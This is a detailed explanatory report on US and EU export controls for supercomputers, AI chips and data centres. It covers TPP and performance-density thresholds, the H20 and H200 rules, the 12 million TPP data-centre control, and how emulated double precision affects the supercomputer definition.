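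Even a repair inside China can need a licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats sending a controlled part to a repair company as a change of end use and end user. No such change occurs if the repairer comes to the machine and the owner keeps possession of the part. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, April 2024) opened certain exceptions for other parts of section 744.23, including the one on chipmaking equipment, but not for supercomputers.

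BIS estimated that the supercomputer control would lead to five extra licence applications a year, against 25 for the rules on chip factories in the same section. This estimate is a poor measure of how many sales the control would prevent. Exporters already needed licences to supply the best-known Chinese centres, which were on the Entity List, so applications for them would not have been extra. The licensing figures also leave out sales that companies drop without applying.

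### Parts made outside the United States

Section 744.23 applies only to items that are subject to the EAR, and a chip that a Taiwanese company makes and sells in Asia may not be. BIS therefore wrote a matching foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(i), which has a technical test and an end-use test.

A foreign-made item passes the technical test if it has the usual link to American technology or software, which for direct products must fall under one of 18 control list entries. It passes the end-use test if the company knows that the item will help to design, build, run or repair a supercomputer in China, or will go into a part for one. An item that passes both tests is subject to the EAR, and section 744.23 generally requires a licence for it, as it would for an American chip. A Taiwanese company's chip can therefore be outside US law when sold for a bank's server but become subject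 to it if the company knows that the chip will go into a supercomputer in China.

Foreign manufacturers have to learn a lot about their customers to apply this rule, and one commenter predicted that many would break it unknowingly. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the burden had grown but argued that a company could quickly rule out most of the foreign direct product rules by working through their criteria. The bureau also has a model certificate that suppliers can use to warn customers that a product may fall under US law. It extended the certificate's use from the AI chip rule to all of the foreign direct product rules.

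Another commenter wanted BIS to exempt low-level goods, arguing that covering them would encourage foreign companies to design American technology out of their products. BIS refused, saying that many such goods are useful at any level of technology. This is a reasonable point for supercomputers, which need many ordinary parts as well as advanced ones. But the commenter's worry was also reasonable, since ordinary parts are the easiest to buy elsewhere.

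In October 2022 BIS also tightened controls on 28 organisations on the Entity List. Exporters already needed a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and a separate rule, known as footnote 4 after the mark beside each name, made more foreign-made goods subject to the EAR. This rule applies whether or not a supercomputer is involved. It covers a foreign-made item that meets a similar technical test if one of the 28 is its buyer, consignee or end user, or if the item goes into something that one of them makes, buys or orders.

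Sixteen of the 28 entities are the supercomputing organisations that BIS listed in 2015, 2019 and 2021. The other 12 are six AI and surveillance companies (including SenseTime and Megvii), three universities and three chip organisations. BIS wrote that all 28 were added to the Entity List between 2015 and 2021, but its table dates the first entry for Northwestern Polytechnical University to 2001 and the entry for a chip institute of the state space company CASC to August 2022.

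BIS interprets footnote 4 broadly. A commenter described a company that buys a product from one of the 28 listed organisations, adds a foreign-made part and sells the result to someone else. The listed organisation neither receives the part nor earns anything from the later sale. BIS replied that the part still needs a licence, because adding it continues the listed organisation's production process.

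### Machines that grow and rules that spread

A supplier that needed no licence for one sale may need one for the next because the customer has expanded its machine. Suppose a Chinese centre has an 80-petaflop machine in one hall and an American company sells it ordinary servers that add another 10. The sale needs no licence under section 744.23 because the machine, at 90 petaflops, is below the limit. A year later, the centre adds 15 petaflops from Chinese suppliers, which makes the machine a supercomputer. If the American company knows about the upgrade, it now needs a licence to supply even a replacement processor for its own servers.

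A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that operators could upgrade their machines quietly. A buyer's statement about end use might then soon be out of date, and a careful exporter would need a new one for every transaction with every Chinese computing site. The commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish a list of known supercomputers instead. BIS promised to add more organisations to the Entity List as it identified them, and said that companies need only evaluate the information that reaches them in the normal course of business. This protects honest suppliers, but it makes the control weakest for machines that their owners keep secret.

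The control also came to cover more places. It applied to Hong Kong from the start, since the EAR treat Hong Kong like mainland China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Macau on 17 January 2023. In November 2023, BIS extended section 744.23 to supercomputers in all the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) counted 21 countries besides China. The group's list had 23 names, but Cyprus was on it only because BIS had not yet removed it after the State Department suspended the embargo.

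The matching rule for foreign-made goods did not expand in the same way and covered only China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's model certificate described it as covering Macau and all of D:5, an error the bureau corrected in April 2024. An American chip for a supercomputer in another D:5 country therefore needs a licence under section 744.23, but the supercomputer rule for foreign-made goods does not bring a similar chip made abroad under US law, although another rule may.

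These changes affected where the control applied and how officials reviewed applications, but not the definition of a supercomputer. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security still had the same speeds, volume and explanatory notes on its website as in October 2022.

The definition also doesn't cover computing power that a Chinese customer rents abroad, because section 744.23 depends on where the supercomputer is. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that Chinese users could send their calculations to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS said it shared the concern and asked the public for ideas. Its November 2026 rule on remote access addresses the problem in a separate section, 744.24. That control does not use petaflops or cubic feet, so BIS did not need to change the supercomputer definition.

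## How do the rules measure AI chips and data centres?

US rules measure both AI chips and the capacity that data centres supply in Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is peak speed multiplied by bit length. BIS adopted this unit in October 2023, a year after it published a chip limit that Nvidia quickly got around.

### The 2022 limit

The October 2022 version of control list entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to transfer at least 600 gigabytes of data per second to and from other chips, not counting memory. Training a large AI model takes many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so slow connections make a chip less useful for that work. The transfer condition also kept most gaming cards off the list,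 because they calculate quickly but have slow connections.

Both numbers fit Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its transfer rate is exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

Since a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the entry by slowing just the connections between chips. Its A800 did the same arithmetic as the A100 but exchanged only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a version of the newer H100 with the transfer rate cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Its arithmetic score was more than three times the limit, but most Chinese companies could still buy it without a licence. Programmers can reduce the effect of slower connections by arranging a calculation so that the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it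 had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### TPP and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the entry in October 2023, effective 17 November. It kept the figure of 4,800. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS replaced the transfer rate with performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula for TPP:

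TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Neural networks do little else. The formula has a 2 in it because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The rate is in trillions per second. For the H100, using its 8-bit speed without the sparsity shortcut:

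- speed on the data sheet: 1,979 trillion operations per second
- multiply-accumulate rate: 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion per second
- TPP: 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

If a chip gets different scores at different precisions, the exporter must use the highest. The H100 runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so its TPP is the same at both. At 64 bits it scores 67 × 64 = 4,288, which would have put it below the limit. TPP therefore counts the low-precision operations that Adjusted Peak Performance ignores. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have equal 8-bit speeds, but National Law Review puts the B200 at 36,000 TPP and the B300 at 54,000, because the B300 is faster at 4 bits.

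Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic circuits made with non-planar transistors, the raised, fin-like kind found in most advanced chips since the mid-2010s. This prevents manufacturers from lowering the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. The A100, at 826 square millimetres, has a density of 6.04.

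The 2023 entry used the two measures together:

| TPP | Performance density | What a seller to China needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Prior notice to BIS, which could then require a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Prior notice to BIS, which could then require a licence |

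Below 4,800 TPP, the entry applies only to chips that their makers design or market for data centres.

The density limit stops manufacturers from dividing a powerful chip into several weaker ones. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a licence. Nvidia would have to cut the design into ten pieces to get each below 1,600 TPP. A buyer would then have to connect ten chips to match one H100, and the connections would slow them down.

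Mondaq calls the tier that needs only prior notice a "gray zone". Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to sit just below that tier. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it falls just outside the last two lines of the table. TPP does not take memory into account, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350.

Memory speed matters most when a trained model is generating text, because the chip has to read a large share of the model's parameters from memory for each word or part of a word. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can therefore run models well even if it is poor at training them. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed.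 This in effect added a new technical limit without changing the entry.

In December 2024, BIS began to control memory as a separate product. Its new paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, 2024). Chinese chip designers need this memory for their own products, so the control affects chips other than Nvidia's.

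The limits also depend on accurate specifications, because TPP is calculated from the manufacturer's own figures. A Chinese company that has its chips made abroad could give the factory false ones. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip factories and the companies that package chips to presume that certain advanced logic chips are 3A090 data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved the designer. In November 2026, BIS removed two of the ways to overcome this presumption for designers in China and several other countries (National Law Review, 2026).

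### The EU's limits

The European Union began to control AI chips in November 2025, with a threshold of 6,000 TPP. In November 2026 it added data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92, the density threshold BIS had set three years earlier. An exporter needs authorisation to send a listed item anywhere outside the EU, although a general authorisation covers many sales to close partners. The American entry applies only to certain destinations and owners.

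The differences show up in four Nvidia products:

| Product | TPP | Density | US entry 3A090 | EU, November 2025 | EU, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 5,285 | 8.7 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

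For a year, the EU limit did not cover the A100, the chip on which BIS had modelled its original control. This probably had little practical effect, because the A100 was five years old by then and Nvidia's chips generally remain subject to American law when a European company resells them. The EU and American rules still treat the gaming card differently, because the EU's density limit applies only to data-centre chips.

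### The January 2026 rule for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 and similar chips to approved customers in China. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 by changing how officials review applications, and did not amend entry 3A090.

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. BIS names two chips that qualify. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both ceilings. BIS seems to have set the ceilings just above the MI325X, much as the Clinton administration set its limit just above the servers due to go on sale in 2001.

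The memory ceiling partly fixes the problem the H20 exposed. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 can read its memory over 40% faster. BIS counts all the bandwidth between the processor and its memory chips, wherever those chips are, unless the exporter has reported it as interconnect bandwidth. The exporter must also report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule sets no ceiling for it.

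BIS also limited the volume of sales. A product's total TPP exported to China and Macau may be no more than 50% of the product's total TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Both totals are counted from the product's first commercial sale in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China. The summary at the start of the rule refers to the amount of product shipped, while the legal text refers to TPP, but for a single model the two give the same limit.

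The condition counts only sales in the United States and China. In the example, American customers would have two-thirds of the chips sold in the two markets, but their share of world supply could be much smaller. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, is therefore not quite right to describe the condition as ensuring that at least half of a product's supply serves the American market. The condition also discourages special designs for China, because a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero, however weak it is.

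The applicant must also promise that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must list any intended remote users from China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chip's specifications.

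Testing affects a chip's route and price. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, and shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Nvidia has its chips made mainly in Taiwan, so an H200 for a customer in Shanghai has to go through the United States first to qualify for the easier review. It would presumably incur a 25% tariff on arrival in the United States, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026).

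The rule is also stricter on exports to a Chinese company's data centres abroad than to those in China. An application to send H200s to its data centre in China gets case-by-case review, but one for a data centre it owns in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, reasoning that companies are more willing to apply when they have a chance of approval.

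### The AI Diffusion Rule

The January 2026 rule concerns chips that Chinese companies buy. In its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS had already tried to limit how much computing capacity other countries could accumulate. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set out the rule, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) summarises it. Exporting advanced chips to any country would have required a licence, with an exception for 18 allies and partners. Many other countries would have had a presumption of approval up to a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

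A separate exception allowed each customer up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Some large data-centre companies could have obtained a general authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one other country.

BIS never enforced this system. In May 2025 it announced in a press release that it would not do so and would write a replacement. A year later the Government Accountability Office found that the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, so it could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress (Holland & Knight, 2026). Companies had to work for eighteen months with regulations that were still legally in place but that the government had said it would not enforce.

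BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country tiers and the related exceptions. It also removed a control on the weights of advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. BIS kept the worldwide scope that the Diffusion Rule had given the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

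### Twelve million TPP

Section 744.24, the new end-use control for data centres, counts only the capacity supplied to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. A chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that this capacity exceeds, or will exceed, 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review worked out how much hardware this is:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
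|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A data centre with 50,000 H100s stays below the threshold if its Chinese customers can use only 700 of them, but one with 800 H100s exceeds it if Chinese customers can use them all. BIS appears to add these customers together, so a data centre would also exceed the threshold if two unrelated Chinese companies could each use 400 of its H100s.

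The threshold is low by the standards of companies that develop leading models. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would total about 32 million TPP, almost three times as much. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 95 servers with eight H100s each exceed the new threshold and draw only about 1 megawatt. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. That comparison is loose, because the Diffusion Rule counted what a customer imported in a year, whatever it did with the chips. A data centre in India that serves only Indian companies can now install any number of chips without triggering section 744.24.

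TPP is also a rate, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer has the chips. A Chinese company that uses 700 H100s for a year does far more computing than one that uses 800 for a week, but only the second exceeds 12 million TPP. A limit on total operations would match the work of training a model more closely, but it would be harder for chip suppliers to apply, because they have to decide before shipping whether they need a licence.

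An operator might try to stay below the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers over several sites. BIS therefore counts "linked data centres" as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and digital links are enough. Suppose three sites each provide 300 H100s to Chinese customers:

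- one site: 300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600 TPP
- three linked sites: 3 × 4,749,600 = 14,248,800 TPP

None of the sites comes close to 12 million on its own. But if they are linked, chips for any of them need a licence. Large cloud companies routinely move work between sites, so many of their data centres could count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese companies from the rest.

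### What the supplier has to find out

A chip supplier cannot read these totals from a data sheet, so it must find out from the data centre how it screens its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

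According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the requirement also covers a customer from another country that trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Knowing who rents the chips is therefore not enough. A Singaporean start-up with a large Chinese client, for example, could count towards the 12 million.

No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case. Data centres that exceeded the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days, from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

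BIS also reinterpreted an older control. Since November 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement covers these entities' subsidiaries in other countries. In the same guidance, BIS (2026) said that genuine data-centre operators need not stop using chips they already had. In November, it said that "for an entity" had always included data centres where such an entity remotely uses more than half of the computing capacity.

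The two controls therefore measure different things, and a data centre can be under one limit and over the other:

- A data centre has 200 B200s, and a Chinese company uses 120 of them. That is 4.32 million TPP, far below 12 million, but 60% of the total, so section 744.23 applies on BIS's reading.
- A data centre has 2,000 B200s, and a Chinese company uses 400. That is only 20% of the total, but it comes to 14.4 million TPP, so section 744.24 applies.

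BIS told companies to report themselves if they had broken the older rule as the agency interpreted it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", which seems fair because a company could reasonably have relied on BIS's earlier advice about renting out capacity.

### Exempt uses and extra countries

The main exemption in section 744.24 covers chip capacity used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network plays next. This capacity needs no licence if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security, and they account for much of the computing at large Chinese internet companies.

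The definition covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. WilmerHale notes that it leaves out any system designed or used to generate new content. A company that ranks videos on a cluster during the day and trains a chatbot on it at night would lose the exemption. Both tasks use the same hardware, so BIS would need usage records or an inspection to detect the chatbot training.

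The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. This requirement has no TPP threshold of its own and applies to any number of 3A090 chips. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports that include the chips' TPP and quantity. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only approved organisations. BIS had moved that country to a more favoured group in July 2026 and approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence.

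These rules do not affect data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. According to National Law Review, a Chinese company can therefore rent more than 12 million TPP there without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

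## Is an AI data centre a supercomputer under these rules?

An AI data centre can count as a supercomputer, because the US definition has no exception for AI. It meets the definition once enough chips work together in a small enough space, which takes about 2,700 of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. The data-centre rule of November 2026 applies at a few hundred of the same chips, so an AI cluster can be far above that limit and still well below the supercomputer one. The supercomputer control in section 744.23 also covers only machines in Macau and the D:5 countries.

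### How many chips reach each limit

To convert a limit into a number of chips, divide it by the matching figure for one chip. For the B300, rounding up to whole chips:

- double precision: 100,000 teraflops ÷ 1.25 = 80,000 chips
- single precision: 200,000 teraflops ÷ 75 = 2,667 chips

The table does the same for four Nvidia chips and adds how many of each it takes to exceed the data-centre threshold. The H100 speeds come from Nvidia's data sheet and the B200 speeds from Glenn Lockwood's online notes on computer hardware. Nvidia's preliminary specification for Rubin lists 17,500 teraflops at 8 bits, for a TPP of 140,000. If a chip has two peak speeds at the same precision, the table uses the higher one, but it leaves out emulated speeds.

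| Chip | 100 petaflops, double precision | 200 petaflops, single precision | More than 12 million TPP | TPP of the smallest supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,493 | 2,986 | 758 | 24 million |
| B200 | 2,703 | 2,667 | 334 | 96 million |
| B300 | 80,000 | 2,667 | 223 | 144 million |
| Rubin | 3,031 | 1,539 | 86 | 215 million |

The H100 reaches the double-precision limit first, at 1,493 chips, but only if its tensor cores count. Without them it would take 2,942.

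The last column shows how far the two rules have diverged. A cluster of H100s becomes a supercomputer at about twice the data-centre threshold, but a cluster of B300s does so at twelve times and a cluster of Rubins at eighteen times. Between the H100 and the B300, the TPP of Nvidia's chips more than tripled while their single-precision speed rose by only 12%, and BIS did not change the supercomputer limit. A cluster of 2,048 B300s, matching the number of chips DeepSeek used for its V3 model, would have 111 million TPP and still not be a supercomputer.

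On paper the two limits look much closer. Multiplying speed by bit length, as TPP does, gives the same result for both halves of the supercomputer definition:

- 100,000 teraflops × 64 bits = 6.4 million
- 200,000 teraflops × 32 bits = 6.4 million

That is about half the data-centre threshold. The limits diverge for AI chips because TPP uses whichever precision gives the highest score, and these chips score much higher at 4, 8 or 16 bits than at 32.

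The meaning of "single precision" is also in some doubt. Nvidia's tensor cores support a format called TF32, which accepts 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. Nvidia has advertised the H100's TF32 speed as "single-precision" throughput, and Exxact, a company that sells AI servers, lists it as "FP32 Tensor Core". Without sparsity, the H100 runs TF32 at about 495 teraflops and the B200 at 1,125. If those speeds counted, 405 H100s or 178 B200s would make a supercomputer, which is fewer than the data-centre rule requires. A 19-bit multiplication does not seem to fit the definition, which says "single-precision (32-bit)". But an exporter who argued this would have to explain why Nvidia's own description was wrong.

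### Does the space limit still exclude anything?

The definition counts computing capacity within 41,600 cubic feet, or 400 of the racks in BIS's example. Nvidia's current rack systems hold 72 chips each. Lockwood puts the rack version of the B300 at 80 teraflops in single precision and 1.3 in double precision, slightly above the version in eight-chip servers. For these racks:

- single precision per rack: 72 × 80 = 5,760 teraflops, or 5.76 petaflops
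- racks needed for 200 petaflops: 35
- chips in 400 racks: 28,800
- speed of 400 racks: 2,304 petaflops in single precision, but only 37 in double precision

Thirty-five racks take up less than 9% of the permitted volume. Even if aisles took up half the floor, there would be room for 200 racks, which would reach almost six times the single-precision limit. The chips in 35 racks draw up to 1,400 watts each, or about 3.5 megawatts in total, so a supercomputer can draw well under the 10 megawatts at which BIS told exporters in May 2025 to look closely at a data centre.

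Even 400 racks with no gaps between them would reach little more than a third of the double-precision limit, so a B300 machine can qualify only on single precision.

The space limit now excludes only machines that are spread out thinly. Suppose an operator puts one eight-chip B300 server in each rack and uses half the floor for aisles. The envelope then holds 200 servers with a combined 120 petaflops in single precision, which is below the limit. The operator could repeat this layout across 1,250 racks, for a total of 10,000 B300s, 750 petaflops and 540 million TPP, without any one envelope containing a supercomputer. This would need more floor space and cabling, but optical links can connect servers across a large hall. The limit may have separated dense scientific machines from ordinary server rooms in 2022, but with current AI hardware it mostly gives operators a reason to leave racks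 half empty.

Lockwood's notes list the rack version of the B300 at 15,000 teraflops at 4 bits without sparsity, or 60,000 TPP per chip. At that figure, three racks would have 12.96 million TPP and exceed the threshold. National Law Review's figure of 54,000 TPP per chip implied that it would take four racks.

### Why AI chips have less double precision

Double-precision circuits take up a lot of a chip's limited area. The multiplication method taught in school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, so this takes 53 × 53 = 2,809 small products. A single-precision number has 24 digits and needs 576 products, while a common 8-bit format has four and needs 16. By this rough count, one double-precision multiplier takes up as much space as about 175 8-bit ones. Other circuitry makes the real ratio smaller, but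 a designer whose customers mainly train and run neural networks still has a strong reason to use the space for circuits that handle shorter numbers.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured how quickly chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025 got faster. Speed doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits and every 1.67 years at 32 bits. At 64 bits it doubled only every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on which chips they included. Over a decade, those rates would multiply 16-bit speed by about 127 and 64-bit speed by between 6 and 29.

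Nvidia went further with the B300, cutting nearly all of the B200's double-precision performance. In return, according to Nvidia, the 4-bit performance of an eight-chip board rose from 72 to 108 petaflops without sparsity. Lockwood calls the B300 "clearly a part optimized for inferencing", meaning running trained models. Exxact advises customers who need double precision to buy the older B200.

Nvidia is unlikely to have done this to avoid export controls, since the B300 still needs a licence for China under the chip entries. But the change shows how much a cluster's status as a supercomputer depends on the chip manufacturer's commercial choices. If Nvidia cut single precision in the same way, a very large AI cluster could fall outside the definition. It has not done so yet. Rubin's preliminary specification has 130 teraflops in single precision, up from the B300's 75, and brings double precision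 back up to 33.

### Emulated double precision

A chip without much double-precision hardware can still produce double-precision results by splitting each number into shorter pieces. The best-known method for multiplying matrices this way is the Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. The idea is easiest to see in ordinary decimal numbers. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers and someone wants 4,738 × 2,156. They split the numbers into 47 and 38, and 21 and 56, and multiply every pair:

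- 47 × 21 = 987, which counts 10,000 times: 9,870,000
- 47 × 56 + 38 × 21 = 3,430, which counts 100 times: 343,000
- 38 × 56 = 2,128
- total: 10,215,128

The answer is exact, although the machine never multiplied a number longer than two digits.

The Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices (grids of numbers). The software first scales each row or column so that its numbers share a common exponent. It then cuts the digits into slices short enough for the tensor cores to multiply without rounding, multiplies the slices in pairs, and adds the results at higher precision. An 8-bit integer holds seven binary digits and a sign, so eight slices cover the 53 digits of a double-precision number. Multiplying two matrices with eight slices each involves 64 pairs, but the software can skip those too small to affect the answer, leaving 36.

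By Lockwood's figures, the rack version of the B200 can do 5,000 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second without sparsity. Dividing by 36 gives a rough ceiling of 139 teraflops of emulated double precision, about three times the chip's native 45. Real programs will be slower because splitting and recombining the numbers takes time.

The B300 has lost most of its 8-bit integer speed as well and would reach only about 4.6 teraflops this way. Its 8-bit floating-point units are much faster, but with them each slice holds only four significant bits. Covering 53 bits takes 14 slices and 105 products, which limits the speed to about 48 teraflops. On that crude estimate, about 2,100 B300s could do 100 petaflops of double-precision matrix multiplication, compared with 80,000 using their native double-precision hardware.

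Accuracy depends on how many slices the software uses. With enough of them, the result can be as accurate as native double precision or better, because the slice multiplications introduce no rounding errors. Accuracy is harder to maintain when one row contains both very large and very small numbers, because scaling them to a common exponent pushes the digits of the small numbers into the last slices or beyond them. Extra slices fix this but require more multiplications. Going from eight slices to nine, for example, raises the number of products from 36 to 45. An emulated speed is therefore hard to interpret unless the manufacturer also states what accuracy it assumes.

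Emulation also helps only with matrix multiplication, which dominates the Linpack test. But many simulations spend most of their time on other operations or waiting for data from memory, and a chip with a high emulated speed may run those simulations no faster.

Rubin's emulated speed is about six times its native speed in double precision and, at 400 teraflops, about three times in single precision. The difference can decide whether a machine is legally a supercomputer. Take a cluster of 600 Rubins:

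| | Native speed | Emulated speed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 20 petaflops | 120 petaflops | 100 petaflops |
| Single precision | 78 petaflops | 240 petaflops | 200 petaflops |

The definition refers to "maximum theoretical" capacity and does not mention emulation. A strict reader could include any speed the manufacturer publishes as a peak. Counting only native speed is more practical, because otherwise a software update could turn an existing cluster into a supercomputer after delivery, and a supplier of spare parts would have no specification to check. It also fits the usual meaning of a chip's peak. With emulation, though, some AI chips can reach at least six times the double-precision figure that this reading would count. BIS could settle the question by adding a note to the definition.

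### When one shipment meets several rules

The chip, supercomputer and data-centre rules apply separately, and satisfying one does not remove the others. These examples show how they combine:

| American export | Chip rule | Supercomputer rule | Data-centre rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 B300s for a Chinese company's cluster in Shanghai | Applies | Does not apply: 30 petaflops in single precision | Applies: 21.6 million TPP |
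| Servers with 3,000 B300s for the same company, in one hall | Applies | Applies at 225 petaflops, if the servers are in a listed entry | Applies: 162 million TPP |
| 3,000 B300s for a data centre in Norway that rents 400 of them to a Chinese company | Does not apply | Does not apply: the machine is in Norway | Applies: 21.6 million TPP |
| Ordinary server processors for a 150-petaflop machine in Shanghai that uses Chinese chips | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |

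The condition about listed entries comes from an oddity in section 744.23. The supercomputer part of the section, as BIS published it in February 2025, names eight control list entries, but not 3A090 or 4A090. A plain AI chip in 3A090 therefore needs a licence for China under the chip rule but not under the supercomputer rule. But exporters classify some advanced chips and servers under 5A002 or 5A992 because they contain encryption, and the supercomputer rule names those entries. Two servers with the same AI performance can fall under different rules because one of them encrypts data.

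Whether a data centre counts as a supercomputer affects how export licences are reviewed. Since January 2026, officials have considered H200 exports to China case by case, but the Federal Register notice allows this only if the transaction is not "prohibited by end user/use controls". The supercomputer rule is one of those controls. Under section 744.23 as it stood in February 2025, data-centre chips at the H200's level faced a presumption of denial for China. The H200 has the same double-precision speed as the H100, so a Chinese buyer that connects 1,493 H200s in one hall has built a supercomputer. Buyers of smaller clusters can therefore rely most safely on the case-by-case policy. BIS could approve a larger cluster under both provisions, but a seller could not count on it.

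In practice, the supercomputer rule adds control over ordinary parts and repairs. According to Morrison Foerster, the data-centre rule covers chips in 3A090 (apart from high-bandwidth memory), computers in 4A090, similar items in other entries, and the related software and technology. It does not require a licence for an ordinary processor going into a data centre.

Cooling equipment falls outside the supercomputer rule unless it belongs to one of the eight entries, although BIS describes cooling as typical of such machines. Networking equipment is partly covered. A network card classified under 5A992 appears to count as an electronic assembly, but 5A991, the entry for ordinary telecommunications equipment, is not on the list. A supplier might therefore need a licence for a server's network card but not for the switch it connects to.

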